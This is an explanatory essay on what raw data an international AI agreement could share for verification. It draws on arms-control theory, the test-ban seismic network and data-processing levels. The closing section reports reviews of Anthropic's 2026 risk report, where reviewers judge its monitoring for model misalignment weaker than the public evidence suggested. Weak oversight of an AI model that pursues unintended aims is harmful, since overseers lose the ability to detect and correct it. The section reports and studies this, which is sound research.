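# What counts as raw data when monitoring AI training and compute use

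## What an AI agreement would have to check, and why the evidence is sensitive

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states to rules about how developers build and use the most powerful AI systems. Verification means checking that the parties keep those rules. In arms control, it has relied on satellite photographs, inspectors and seismometers. For AI, much of the evidence would come from the computers and the buildings that house them. It would include logs of what the chips did, measurements of the electricity they drew, and saved copies of the models they produced. Companies already keep many such records for their own purposes, but showing them to a rival state can reveal commercial and military secrets.

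An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. In training, a computer sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Engineers measure both kinds of work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the largest training run up to that time at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training on that scale takes thousands of specialized chips in large datacenters.

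As of December 2026, the United States and China have talked about AI without announcing any limit that a monitor could check. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, but no restrictions on AI development. When Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describes an understanding that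 no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how that would work. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, observed that the statement left the pacing mechanisms undefined. Verification is one of the things still missing, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier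 AI*, argue that it could widen the range of things on which the two countries can cooperate.

### Possible rules and the four subgoals

Proposals differ widely in what they would limit. The simplest rules concern total computation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a set number of operations. The agreement is meant to provide warning, and it allows any run that a party is willing to declare and have monitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely.

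Other rules fall between these and concern the type of work or the condition of a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research institute RAND, gives examples. Developers might have to test their models regularly for risks to international security, and hold back large-scale deployment of any model whose risks they cannot manage. They might have to publish how much computation each model took to train. A treaty could restrict models specialized for military purposes. It could also require a country to share access to a particular model, and the recipients would then want proof that the answers they get come from that model and not from a weaker one.

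Baker and colleagues argue that most of the checking is the same for all these rules, though the rules look different. The verifier (the party that checks) has to establish which models, data and code the operator (the party that runs the chips) actually used, and can then apply whatever test the rule requires. The working paper covers only large-scale work, which it defines as using thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. It adds that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, since the most advanced development was already near that scale in early 2025.

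This restriction spares small firms and home computers, but it leaves gaps. A verifier might confirm that 90% of a model's training data obeyed a rule and still be unable to confirm that the rest did, because a violation confined to a small share of the data needs little computation. A powerful model might also be able to do harm without running on thousands of chips.

Within that scope Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. The first two concern work that the operator declares, the other two work that the operator does not declare:

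1. Declared work is described truthfully. The models and their outputs came about in the way the operator claims.
2. Declared work obeys the rules. The models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
3. Known datacenters do no undeclared work. The operator's declarations account for all the large-scale computing done there.
4. No datacenters are hidden, and no party has a large scattered collection of chips that it could use for violations.

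If all four statements are true, the operator has not used large-scale computing against the rules. But the scheme is only as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch 95% of violations under three of the subgoals and 20% under the fourth, an operator set on cheating would choose the fourth. The whole scheme would therefore offer about 20% protection. (This rule of thumb ignores small violations that add up across several subgoals.) Even full success would show only that the parties kept the rule as written. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a cap on operations or a passing test score makes anyone safer.

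Checking the fourth subgoal depends largely on satellites, informants and intelligence services, because no log from a declared site can prove that there are no undeclared sites. Data from operators matters most for the first three subgoals. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of this data: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They expect that operators could get around all three until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner, though their effectiveness would depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

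### Why a state may refuse to show that it is complying

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare because inspectors learn too much. They find that fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because a state that wants to prove its good behaviour can let the other side in to look. But inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no prohibited weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal therefore has to meet a transparency requirement (cheating is likely enough to be detected) and a security requirement (monitoring does not give the other side too large an advantage). Measures that help meet the first can make it impossible to meet the second.

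They make the argument precise with a model of two states. State B may arm in secret. State A watches, and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. In each period B can spend an amount *k* on arming, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known to everyone at once. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ. An agreement saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and A can offer B up to the whole of that saving, *S*, as a reward for compliance. When B admits no inspectors, a deal is possible only if

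δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *W* is what B can expect from a conflict once it has new weapons, *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts later payoffs. The left side is the reward B risks losing, weighted by the chance that its cheating is exposed. The right side is what B would gain by cheating, minus the cost. If λ = 0.1, for example, the chance of exposure in one period is 0.19 when τ = 0.1 and 0.64 when τ = 0.6.

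Inspections raise τ, which helps, but in the model they may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. If that shift is large, A does better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out. Under some conditions, no degree of openness satisfies both sides.

The historical evidence comes from three periods that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The remaining inspections could not reassure the outside world. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful arms limits covered only large warships,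 which states could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own.

Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, where hawks demand more inspection than the other side will grant. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks have this power only because inspection is so revealing. The two accounts are hard to separate in practice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were valuable because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical finding. The treaty signed that year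 did not ban underground tests.

The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It is high for battleships, which don't look like cargo vessels, and low for the many military drones that look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When distinguishability is low, a verifier has to look more closely, and when integration is high, each look reveals more about unrelated things.

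Long-range missiles are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and have few uses, and states have managed to limit them. Military nuclear technology is hard to tell apart from peaceful nuclear technology, but its uses are narrow enough that states have accepted intensive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. States have reached agreements on almost none of the technologies in this zone, which include drones, cyber weapons and space systems.

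AI computing seems to lie close to that zone. An operator can switch a cluster of chips from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software, with no change visible from outside the building. The information at risk is also unusually valuable. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms, and training and user data. The weights are perhaps the most valuable, since a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Limiting an agreement to very large clusters would bring AI somewhat closer to the nuclear example, because fewer sites and users would be inspected. Some of the difference would remain, since the largest clusters are also likely to hold the most valuable models.

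None of this gives parties a reason to make an agreement they don't already want. Daley's imagined treaty depends on both governments wanting reciprocal warning. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

### Two ways to organize the checking

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the evidence of arming is public and never points to a state that has not armed. This simplification matters for AI because actual measurements produce false alarms and experts disagree about what they mean. Somebody has to receive the data, interpret it and persuade governments to accept a result they may not want to hear.

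One arrangement has an agency collect the evidence, keep it confidential and tell the parties what it has concluded. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* refers to it in its title. The secretariat in Daley's treaty would be similar. The two countries would govern it jointly, and it would compare narrowly specified records of chip use with chip inventories, then request access to a site if something looked wrong. Few people would see sensitive material, but a government that doubted the agency's conclusion would have no records of its own to check it against. It would have to trust the agency's staff, methods and choice of what to report.

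The other arrangement sends the same data to every party, and each analyses it with its own staff and methods, as members of the nuclear test-ban system do with seismic recordings. A government can then repeat a rival's calculation, and the parties can use the evidence to resolve a dispute about a suspicious event. But every party also receives whatever else the records contain, and nobody can take it back. Daley warns that better AI analysis will improve detection but also make it easier to extract unrelated secrets from monitoring data. A record that looks harmless when a state hands it over may reveal more to analysts a few years later.

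Baker and colleagues study how to check compliance but do not say which organizations should do it, so their four subgoals fit either arrangement. The second has stricter data requirements. Each state would need raw data, meaning the earliest stored record of a measurement, from which an outsider can recompute a finding and test other explanations. The operator and its government would also have to be willing to let a rival keep a copy. It is an open question whether any record of AI training or computing meets both conditions. If an operator must filter a record before sharing it, it is also unclear how much independent checking the remaining data would allow.

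## How seismic recordings came to be shared whole

Seismic recordings come close to meeting both conditions, at least between governments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size, whether underground, under water or in the atmosphere. The treaty has not entered into force because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network already operates under a preparatory body in Vienna, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* puts the planned network at 321 stations and 16 laboratories, with more than 90% of these facilities already working. Of the stations, 170 are seismic. The others detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, or collect radioactive particles and gases from the air.

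A member state can get this network's waveforms as well as a list of suspicious events. A waveform is the full series of numbers that a station recorded as the ground moved, so the state can use it to redo the analysis.

### From the ground to a national data centre

Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe the equipment that a recording passes through. When waves from an explosion or a small earthquake reach a station some hundreds of kilometres away, a seismometer in a borehole or vault responds to the motion in three perpendicular directions. A digitizer converts the response into whole numbers, called counts, at least 40 times a second, and adds timestamps that must be accurate to within 10 milliseconds. Three channels at that rate produce over ten million numbers a day. The station also reports whether its clock is correct, whether a calibration signal is running, and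 whether someone has opened the lid of the vault.

Before the data leave the station, a device there adds a digital signature, a short number calculated from the data and a secret (private) key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the data came from that device and that nobody has changed them since. The private key sits in tamper-resistant hardware, which reports any attempt to interfere with it. In the newer of the two data formats, the station signs each channel separately and then the whole packet, which covers less than ten seconds of motion for most channels.

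Most stations transmit by satellite dish to a ground station, and a land line carries the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The 50 primary seismic stations transmit continuously and must deliver at least 98% of the expected data, and 97% should arrive within five minutes. Each keeps at least a week of recordings, so an interrupted link need not leave a gap in the record. The 120 auxiliary stations send data only on request. Once the primary stations have detected an event, the centre requests the relevant stretch of recording from every auxiliary station within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of it, and from more distant ones that probably recorded it too.

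In Vienna the data go into a database before any analysis begins. Software then marks faulty stretches, filters out noise and searches for sudden increases in the signal by comparing its average size over one second with its average over about a minute. In one typical set of instructions, the program records a detection when the one-second average is 3.5 times the longer average for low-frequency vertical motion, or six times for high-frequency motion. A higher threshold produces fewer false detections but misses more weak signals, so two competent analysts could already differ at this step.

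The software next works out which detections at different stations belong to the same event. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, automatic lists go out one, four and six hours after an event, and analysts publish a corrected bulletin within two days. An average of more than 30 gigabytes a day moves into and out of the centre. At the receiving end are national data centres, often a country's earthquake institute or radiation agency, which can download both the analysed results and the recordings behind them. (The CTBTO trains and equips states that lack the means to do this.)

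The treaty makes this access a right for every party, regardless of its wealth or technical skill. Article IV requires the organization's secretariat to "make available all data, both raw and processed" to every party, and to give "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data" (CTBTO, 2023). The secretariat must keep the raw data as well as its own results. It must also disclose the techniques it used to process and analyse the data to any party that asks, so a state that doubts a result can repeat the centre's method as well as try its own.

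The centre reports when and where an event happened. The treaty's Protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states, including whether it was a violation.

### Level I and Level II

The original plan was to share full seismic recordings only on request. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a seismic monitoring system, two decades before there was a treaty to monitor. The group's third report, Conference on Disarmament (1984), divided the data into two levels. Level I consisted of basic measurements of each detected signal, such as its arrival time, amplitude and period, which stations would report routinely and with little delay. Level II consisted of the waveforms themselves, which governments would have to request through an international data centre.

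Communications and equipment limited what the experts could propose. Level I data were to travel over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication system, which in many remote places was the only practical way to send data quickly. Many stations still made analog recordings, and the experts were working out a common format for exchanging digital waveforms on magnetic tape.

Level I reports required a good deal of trust in the people who made them. Someone at the station, or a program there, had to notice a signal, decide that it was worth reporting and measure it correctly. A weak signal that nobody noticed did not appear in the report. The 1984 report treats this mainly as a workload problem, since extracting the measurements by existing methods was laborious. But it also cites national studies in which waveforms gave more accurate locations and helped to identify the reflected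 waves that show how deep an event was. Depth helps to tell earthquakes from bombs, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can place a bomb.

The first large trial ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984 and used only Level I data. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013) counts 75 stations in 37 countries, with experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Dahlman, a Swedish seismologist, chaired the group at the time. The progress report (Conference on Disarmament, 1986) calls the trial very successful. The weather network had delivered the data undistorted in many parts of the world, and most of the procedures had worked.

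The second trial, in the spring of 1991, added waveforms. For 42 days, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations, and Canberra joined the other three cities as a data centre. In the preliminary results (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), stations reported about 65,000 signal arrivals, more than half of which the centres could not match to any event. Countries also sent over 80,000 waveform segments. In segments they had requested, the centres found several hundred more arrivals. The waveforms considerably improved the lists of events, especially the depth estimates, but the experts wanted more study before quantifying the improvement.

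The weather network handled files of this size only moderately well. Many countries therefore used computer links instead. The national reports totaled about 500 megabytes, or 12 megabytes a day. Today's daily traffic is about 2,500 times larger, though the comparison is rough because the modern figure covers four monitoring technologies and data sent in both directions.

By the third trial, which began in 1995, continuous transmission had become practical. Dahlman describes a network in which 43 primary stations sent digital data online continuously and 90 auxiliary stations sent it on request, with a single experimental centre in Washington. Sixty countries took part. The trial continued while the CTBTO built its own system in Vienna, which adopted the trial's design and much of its software. The Washington centre closed in March 2000.

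The experts' stated reasons for moving to waveforms were better event lists and cheaper communications. Continuous waveforms also let a receiving state decide for itself what counts as a signal, whereas with Level I data it had to accept the station's decision. The state can also reanalyze an old recording years later with a better method.

### Proving that a record is genuine without hiding it

When a monitoring station on one state's territory sends seismic data to another state, the receiving state worries that the host will alter or replace the data. Encrypting the data with a key that the host doesn't have would make this much harder. But the host then couldn't read the data leaving its territory, and might reasonably suspect that the equipment was reporting on military bases as well as earthquakes.

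*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem to early designs for verifying a comprehensive test ban. Such verification requires what Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls message authentication without secrecy, in which the receiver can be sure that the data are genuine and the host can read everything that is sent.

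The authentication depends on adding something to the message that the receiver expects to find. In an example Simmons gives, the information is a 48-bit number, and the sender attaches 16 zeros to it before encrypting all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts the result and accepts it only if the 16 zeros are there. A forger who lacks the encryption key can do no better than guess. Of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible encrypted messages, 2<sup>48</sup> would pass the test, so the chance that a single guess succeeds is

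2<sup>48</sup> / 2<sup>64</sup> = 2<sup>−16</sup>, or 1 in 65,536.

Each additional zero halves that chance. This protects the receiver, but the host still can't read the message. If one key both encrypts and decrypts, the host can't have it in advance, because it could then forge messages. The host has to trust the sender until each exchange is over and it receives the key. If the cipher uses separate keys for encryption and decryption, the host can hold the decryption key from the start and read each message before passing it on. It can't work out the encryption key, so it still can't forge messages.

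This arrangement therefore rules out only encryption that prevents the host from reading the data. The satellite link may still encrypt the data against eavesdroppers, because by then the host, which operates the station, has had the chance to read them. The present network follows the same principle by sending signatures alongside readable data.

A treaty with many members has a further reason to use separate keys for signing and checking records. If the same secret key did both, every government able to check the data could also forge them. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia, recommends public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring and would apply it at all critical stations. Someone must still control the private keys, and in the network that Coyne and colleagues describe, the CTBTO issues and maintains them. By 1983, however,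 cryptographers had designed a system in which several parties sign the data and could forge them undetectably only if all of them acted together.

The host's assurance also has a weakness, because some signature schemes can carry a hidden message that the host cannot detect, even though it can read all of the open one. This is Simmons's main result, and it gives a host good reason to examine the signature scheme as well as the data.

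### What the shared record can settle

The network recorded all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, and member states had the time, place, depth and magnitude of the explosions within two hours. These were easy cases in one respect, because North Korea announced the tests. When nobody admits to an event, governments have to rely on the analysis.

As of 2012, the International Data Centre's most effective test for telling explosions from earthquakes compared two measures of size. One, *m*<sub>b</sub>, comes from waves that travel through the Earth. The other, *M*<sub>s</sub>, comes from slower waves that travel along its surface. If an earthquake and an underground explosion have the same *m*<sub>b</sub>, the explosion will have the smaller *M*<sub>s</sub>. An outsider with the waveforms can measure both again, using other filters or other stations, and check whether the conclusion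 holds. Estimating an explosion's energy from its magnitude is harder, because the relation depends on the local rock and water.

Waveforms can show that an event was probably an explosion, but they cannot reliably show that it was nuclear. The CTBTO relies on radioactive particles and gases to confirm that, and these may take days or weeks to drift to a station. Mining companies also set off large explosions, and the treaty asks states to voluntarily report any chemical blast of 300 tonnes or more so that nobody mistakes it for a nuclear test.

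The 1991 trial offers a rough measure of how far analysts agree when they share their data. The four centres exchanged results daily to reconcile them, yet only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' results, and about 60% appeared in at least three. This is weak evidence about disputes today. Many of the events were small quarry blasts and rock bursts, some centres were short of staff or had software trouble, and everyone worked under time pressure. The experts had also not yet studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes. But the result does show that equal access to data doesn't by itself lead analysts to the same conclusions, though it does let them go back to the same stretch of recording and find where they disagreed.

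If they still disagree, one state can ask another under the treaty to explain an event, and the other must reply within 48 hours. The asking state can also request an inspection based on the network's data, its own lawfully collected intelligence or both. Neither procedure is available until the treaty enters into force.

### Limits on the data and on who may use them

A waveform is of little use unless the reader knows how strongly the sensor responds at each frequency, because that information is needed to convert the recorded counts into ground motion. The network's standards require the calibration to be accurate to within 5% in amplitude. Since magnitude rises with the logarithm of amplitude, a 5% error changes it by only about 0.02. A reader who assumed a sensor was half as sensitive as it really was would overestimate the magnitude by 0.3, which could matter a great deal when comparing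 *m*<sub>b</sub> and *M*<sub>s</sub>.

A signature also does not show that the sensor was working properly. It protects the numbers only from changes made after signing. To detect earlier faults, the recipient depends on calibration tests, reports on the state of the vault and, above all, comparison with other stations.

Access to the data is also restricted. Article IV protects confidential information that monitoring may reveal about civil and military facilities, and each state may use the data only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty. Scientists can apply for access, but under the terms in CTBTO's *vDec* they must sign a contract, they receive only what their project needs, and they may not pass the data on. They can publish their findings but not the raw data, so a reader who wants to check such a paper also needs a contract or a government account. Seismologists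 have long objected to this. The minutes of their international federation, FDSN (2003), mention a letter asking the CTBTO for "full and unrestricted release of data", to which it had not yet replied. The trial data were easier for scientists to get. IRIS, a consortium of American research institutions, holds waveforms from the 1991 trial in its archive.

The most serious limit is that the host state controls the station. States own and operate the stations on their territory, although the CTBTO's secretariat has authority over the network as a whole. The protocol for continuous data lets either side end the transmission with a short message. Article IV forbids states to interfere with the monitoring system, but that obligation, too, awaits the treaty's entry into force. A station's silence does not show interference on its own, because the CTBTO also lists ordinary causes, including power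 cuts and rodents that eat the cables.

A host can stop transmitting, but the seismic waves also reach its neighbours, which limits what it gains. Dahlman points out that scientists have built many seismic stations as good as the treaty's own. Together, these stations can monitor a given area far better than the official network alone. Governments can rely on data from stations they don't control largely because someone else may have recorded the same waves.

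The following properties make seismic waveforms shareable:

1. The signal crosses borders. A state can record an event without entering the territory where it happened.
2. Others can record the same event. Several stations under different owners pick up the waves, so a false or missing record from one of them can be found out.
3. The record reveals little beyond the event. It shows roughly where, when, how deep and how large a disturbance was, and very little about how a weapon works or what else goes on at the site.
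4. The host can read everything that leaves its territory. Since the content needs no protection from the host, a signature is enough to prove that it is genuine.
5. Calibration links the numbers to a physical quantity. Analysts in any country can convert counts into ground motion and apply their own methods.
6. Nature supplies test cases. Earthquakes happen every day, and every party can use them to check its stations and its analysts without waiting for a violation.
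7. The full record is small enough to send and keep. Nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the continuous recordings will matter.

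## What "raw" means, and whom each processing step asks us to trust

The test-ban treaty entitles every party to data "both raw and processed". Seismologists can work with such a loose term because they largely agree that the waveform is the record to share. AI monitoring has no such convention yet, so a government that promised its rival "raw data" might mean every reading from every chip, or a monthly total from each site.

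### Definitions from satellites, laboratories and philosophy

Satellite operators define raw data by its place in a chain of processing. NASA sorts its Earth-observation data into levels from 0 to 4. Level 0 is the instrument's full-resolution output, after NASA has reassembled the transmission and removed duplicates and the headers that the radio link added. Level 1A adds timestamps and calibration coefficients, and Level 1B gives the readings in the instrument's units. Level 2 consists of quantities derived from the readings, such as ground elevation. Level 3 places these on a regular grid, and Level 4 includes model output.

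NASA describes its Level 0 products as raw data. *Processing Levels*, from the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), reserves the term for the earlier serial stream as it arrives from the satellite, before anyone has separated its channels. The difference would matter only to someone who suspected an error in reconstructing the Level 0 data from that stream.

Calibration makes a bigger difference. In CEOS's scheme, Level 1A data come with calibration coefficients that are not applied until Level 1B. TERRA-REF, a crop-research project that adapted NASA's levels to its field sensors, notes that a user can fully recover Level 0 from Level 1A but not from Level 1B. Multiplying by a known coefficient is easy to undo, but rounding is not, and a user without the coefficients cannot undo either. A recipient who doubts the calibration therefore needs the Level 1A data.

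American laboratory regulations define raw data by what a reader needs to do with it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), section 58.3(k), the raw data of a nonclinical study are the worksheets, records, memoranda and notes, or exact copies of them, that result from original observations and activities and are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report". A technician's handwritten note about a discarded sample can therefore be raw data, although no instrument produced it. Spectroscopy, a trade magazine, reads the definition as also covering data derived from the laboratory's first observations. The FDA, the American drug regulator, asks companies in its guidance to include raw data when they submit full study reports.

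Careless drafting has caused trouble in this field. LCGC North America, another trade magazine, criticizes a regulator for putting the requirement for full reconstruction in an explanatory passage instead of the definition. Training materials then repeated the definition without the requirement. Spectroscopy adds that the European Union's rules on manufacturing documents use the term "raw data" without defining it.

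Some scholars doubt that raw data exist. *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), a collection of essays edited by the media historian Lisa Gitelman, argues that people always make choices about what to record, and in what categories, before they have any data. Seismic waveforms fit this description, since somebody chose the site, the three directions of motion and the rate of 40 samples a second. The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli counts an object as data when people treat it as potential evidence for a claim and can pass it on to others, so the same object may be data in one inquiry but irrelevant in another.

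These arguments show that no level of processing is raw for every purpose. Some records are still less processed than others, because anyone with a Level 1A file can produce the Level 1B file, and the reverse is often impossible. It makes more sense to ask whether a record is raw enough for a particular question. Suppose a rule capped the energy that a datacenter could use in a month. A rival could use daily meter readings to add up the total and look for odd days, but those readings would be nearly useless for finding out whether the datacenter had trained a model or answered customers' questions.

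For any given question, three tests show whether a record is raw enough:

1. Recomputation. Can an outsider start from the record and arrive at the same finding?
2. Rival explanations. Can an outsider check whether something else, such as a faulty sensor or an unusual but permitted job, would have produced the same finding?
3. Omissions. Can an outsider notice that part of the record is missing?

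The laboratory rule is mainly about recomputation. The test-ban network also makes omissions fairly easy to detect, because its stations transmit continuously and timestamp everything. But the earliest stored record may fail all three tests. If a device averages its readings before saving anything, the average is the earliest record, and for some questions no raw data exist.

### From the sensor to the verdict

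A measurement goes through several operations before a government reaches a conclusion about it. At each one, the recipient may have to trust someone for accuracy (the numbers are right), completeness (nothing relevant is missing) or correct use of the filter (only the agreed operation was used to produce the data received).

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A meter takes four readings of a datacenter's load, in arbitrary units. The datacenter runs one of four jobs: permitted or forbidden work, on a large or small model. Permitted work produces a steady load, and forbidden work produces an alternating one. Large models produce a higher load than small ones. The model's size is a trade secret.

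| Job | Full record | First and third readings | Average | Highest minus lowest | Any reading above 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, small model | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60 | 0 | No |
| Permitted, large model | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80 | 80 | 0 | No |
| Forbidden, small model | 40, 80, 40, 80 | 40, 40 | 60 | 40 | No |
| Forbidden, large model | 60, 100, 60, 100 | 60, 60 | 80 | 40 | Yes |

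Someone has to choose where to measure before taking any reading. A meter on one building's supply doesn't measure the power used next door, and no later analysis can fill that gap. The recipient has to trust whoever placed the meter to have covered everything relevant, and whoever maintains it to keep it accurate. A seismologist with the same worry can check data from a station in another country, but there is usually no independent meter to check a load meter against.

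Sampling discards whatever happens between readings. An instrument that takes 40 samples a second cannot faithfully show anything that repeats more than 20 times a second. In the example, a recipient who gets only the first and third readings cannot tell the permitted job on a small model from the forbidden job on a large one, because both give 60, 60. The recipient relies on whoever sets the sampling rate to make the record complete. A fixed, published rate reduces that reliance, because missing readings then leave gaps in the timestamps. If the operator could choose when to take readings, the recipient would also have to trust it not to choose convenient moments.

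Calibration uses measured coefficients to convert the instrument's numbers into physical units, so the recipient has to trust whoever measured them. The seismometers' counts, for instance, mean little without their coefficients. If the example's meter read 25% too high, a steady load of 80 would appear as 100 and set off an alarm at 90. To look for the mistake, a recipient would need the uncorrected readings and the coefficients, because someone who received only the corrected values would have nothing to compare them with.

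Averaging removes the variation within each interval. In the example, only this variation distinguishes permitted from forbidden work, so the averages can't be used to detect a violation. How much this matters for real power readings depends on the length of the interval. Averaging also hides decisions about missing data. If one of four readings fails and the other three are 60, the average is 60 if the program skips the gap and 45 if it counts the gap as zero. The recipient has to trust whoever wrote or ran the program to have used the filter correctly.

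Selecting keeps some readings intact and drops others. Under the original plan for seismic monitoring, stations would have reported only the signals that somebody there had noticed. Each reading that arrives may be accurate and carry a valid signature, but the signature doesn't show whether the sender left out other readings, so the recipient still has to trust the sender for completeness. Numbering the packets in sequence would reveal that one was missing, but not what it contained.

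Redaction removes material because it is sensitive. The recipient often knows there is a gap, which is an advantage over silent selection. But the redactor usually cannot fully justify the cut without revealing the sensitive material. The recipient has to trust that the missing material is what the redactor says it is, and that it would not have changed the finding.

Classifying replaces a record with a label. The question in the table's last column sorts jobs into "above 90" and "not above 90". It catches one of the two forbidden jobs and misses the other. A label also conceals how close a case was, since loads of 89 and 10 get the same answer. The recipient trusts the designer of the classifier for accuracy, and whoever runs it for correct use of the filter. (Cryptographic proofs can reduce the second kind of trust, but not the first.)

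Issuing a verdict adds a judgment about how much doubt is acceptable, and a one-word verdict leaves out any disagreement among the people who reached it. The recipient now relies for everything on a trusted intermediary, meaning a person, body, device or program whose handling of the data the recipient cannot check. The test-ban treaty avoids this last step by leaving final judgments to its member states.

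The order of these steps varies. A chip may average its readings before it stores anything, and a company may select its evidence twice, once for an internal report and again for the public. Reviews of one such report show how much the later steps can matter.

### Anthropic's risk report, with and without redactions

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, says that the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also gave a fuller, internal version of the report to METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

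Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public version was accurate, a careful reader would still have formed too favourable a view because the examples were missing.

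The reviewers depended on Anthropic too. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the internal report, so they saw only what Anthropic had chosen to include and could not check the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Members of the public who read the review learn that something important is missing and in which direction it points, but they cannot recompute the finding.

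Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review its assessment, and the model raised a similar point, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that the model judged among the most informative about alignment, when the company could have printed an abstracted version. The model began by acknowledging its conflict of interest. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

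Anthropic gave METR much more for a second study, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but not most of what led to them. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

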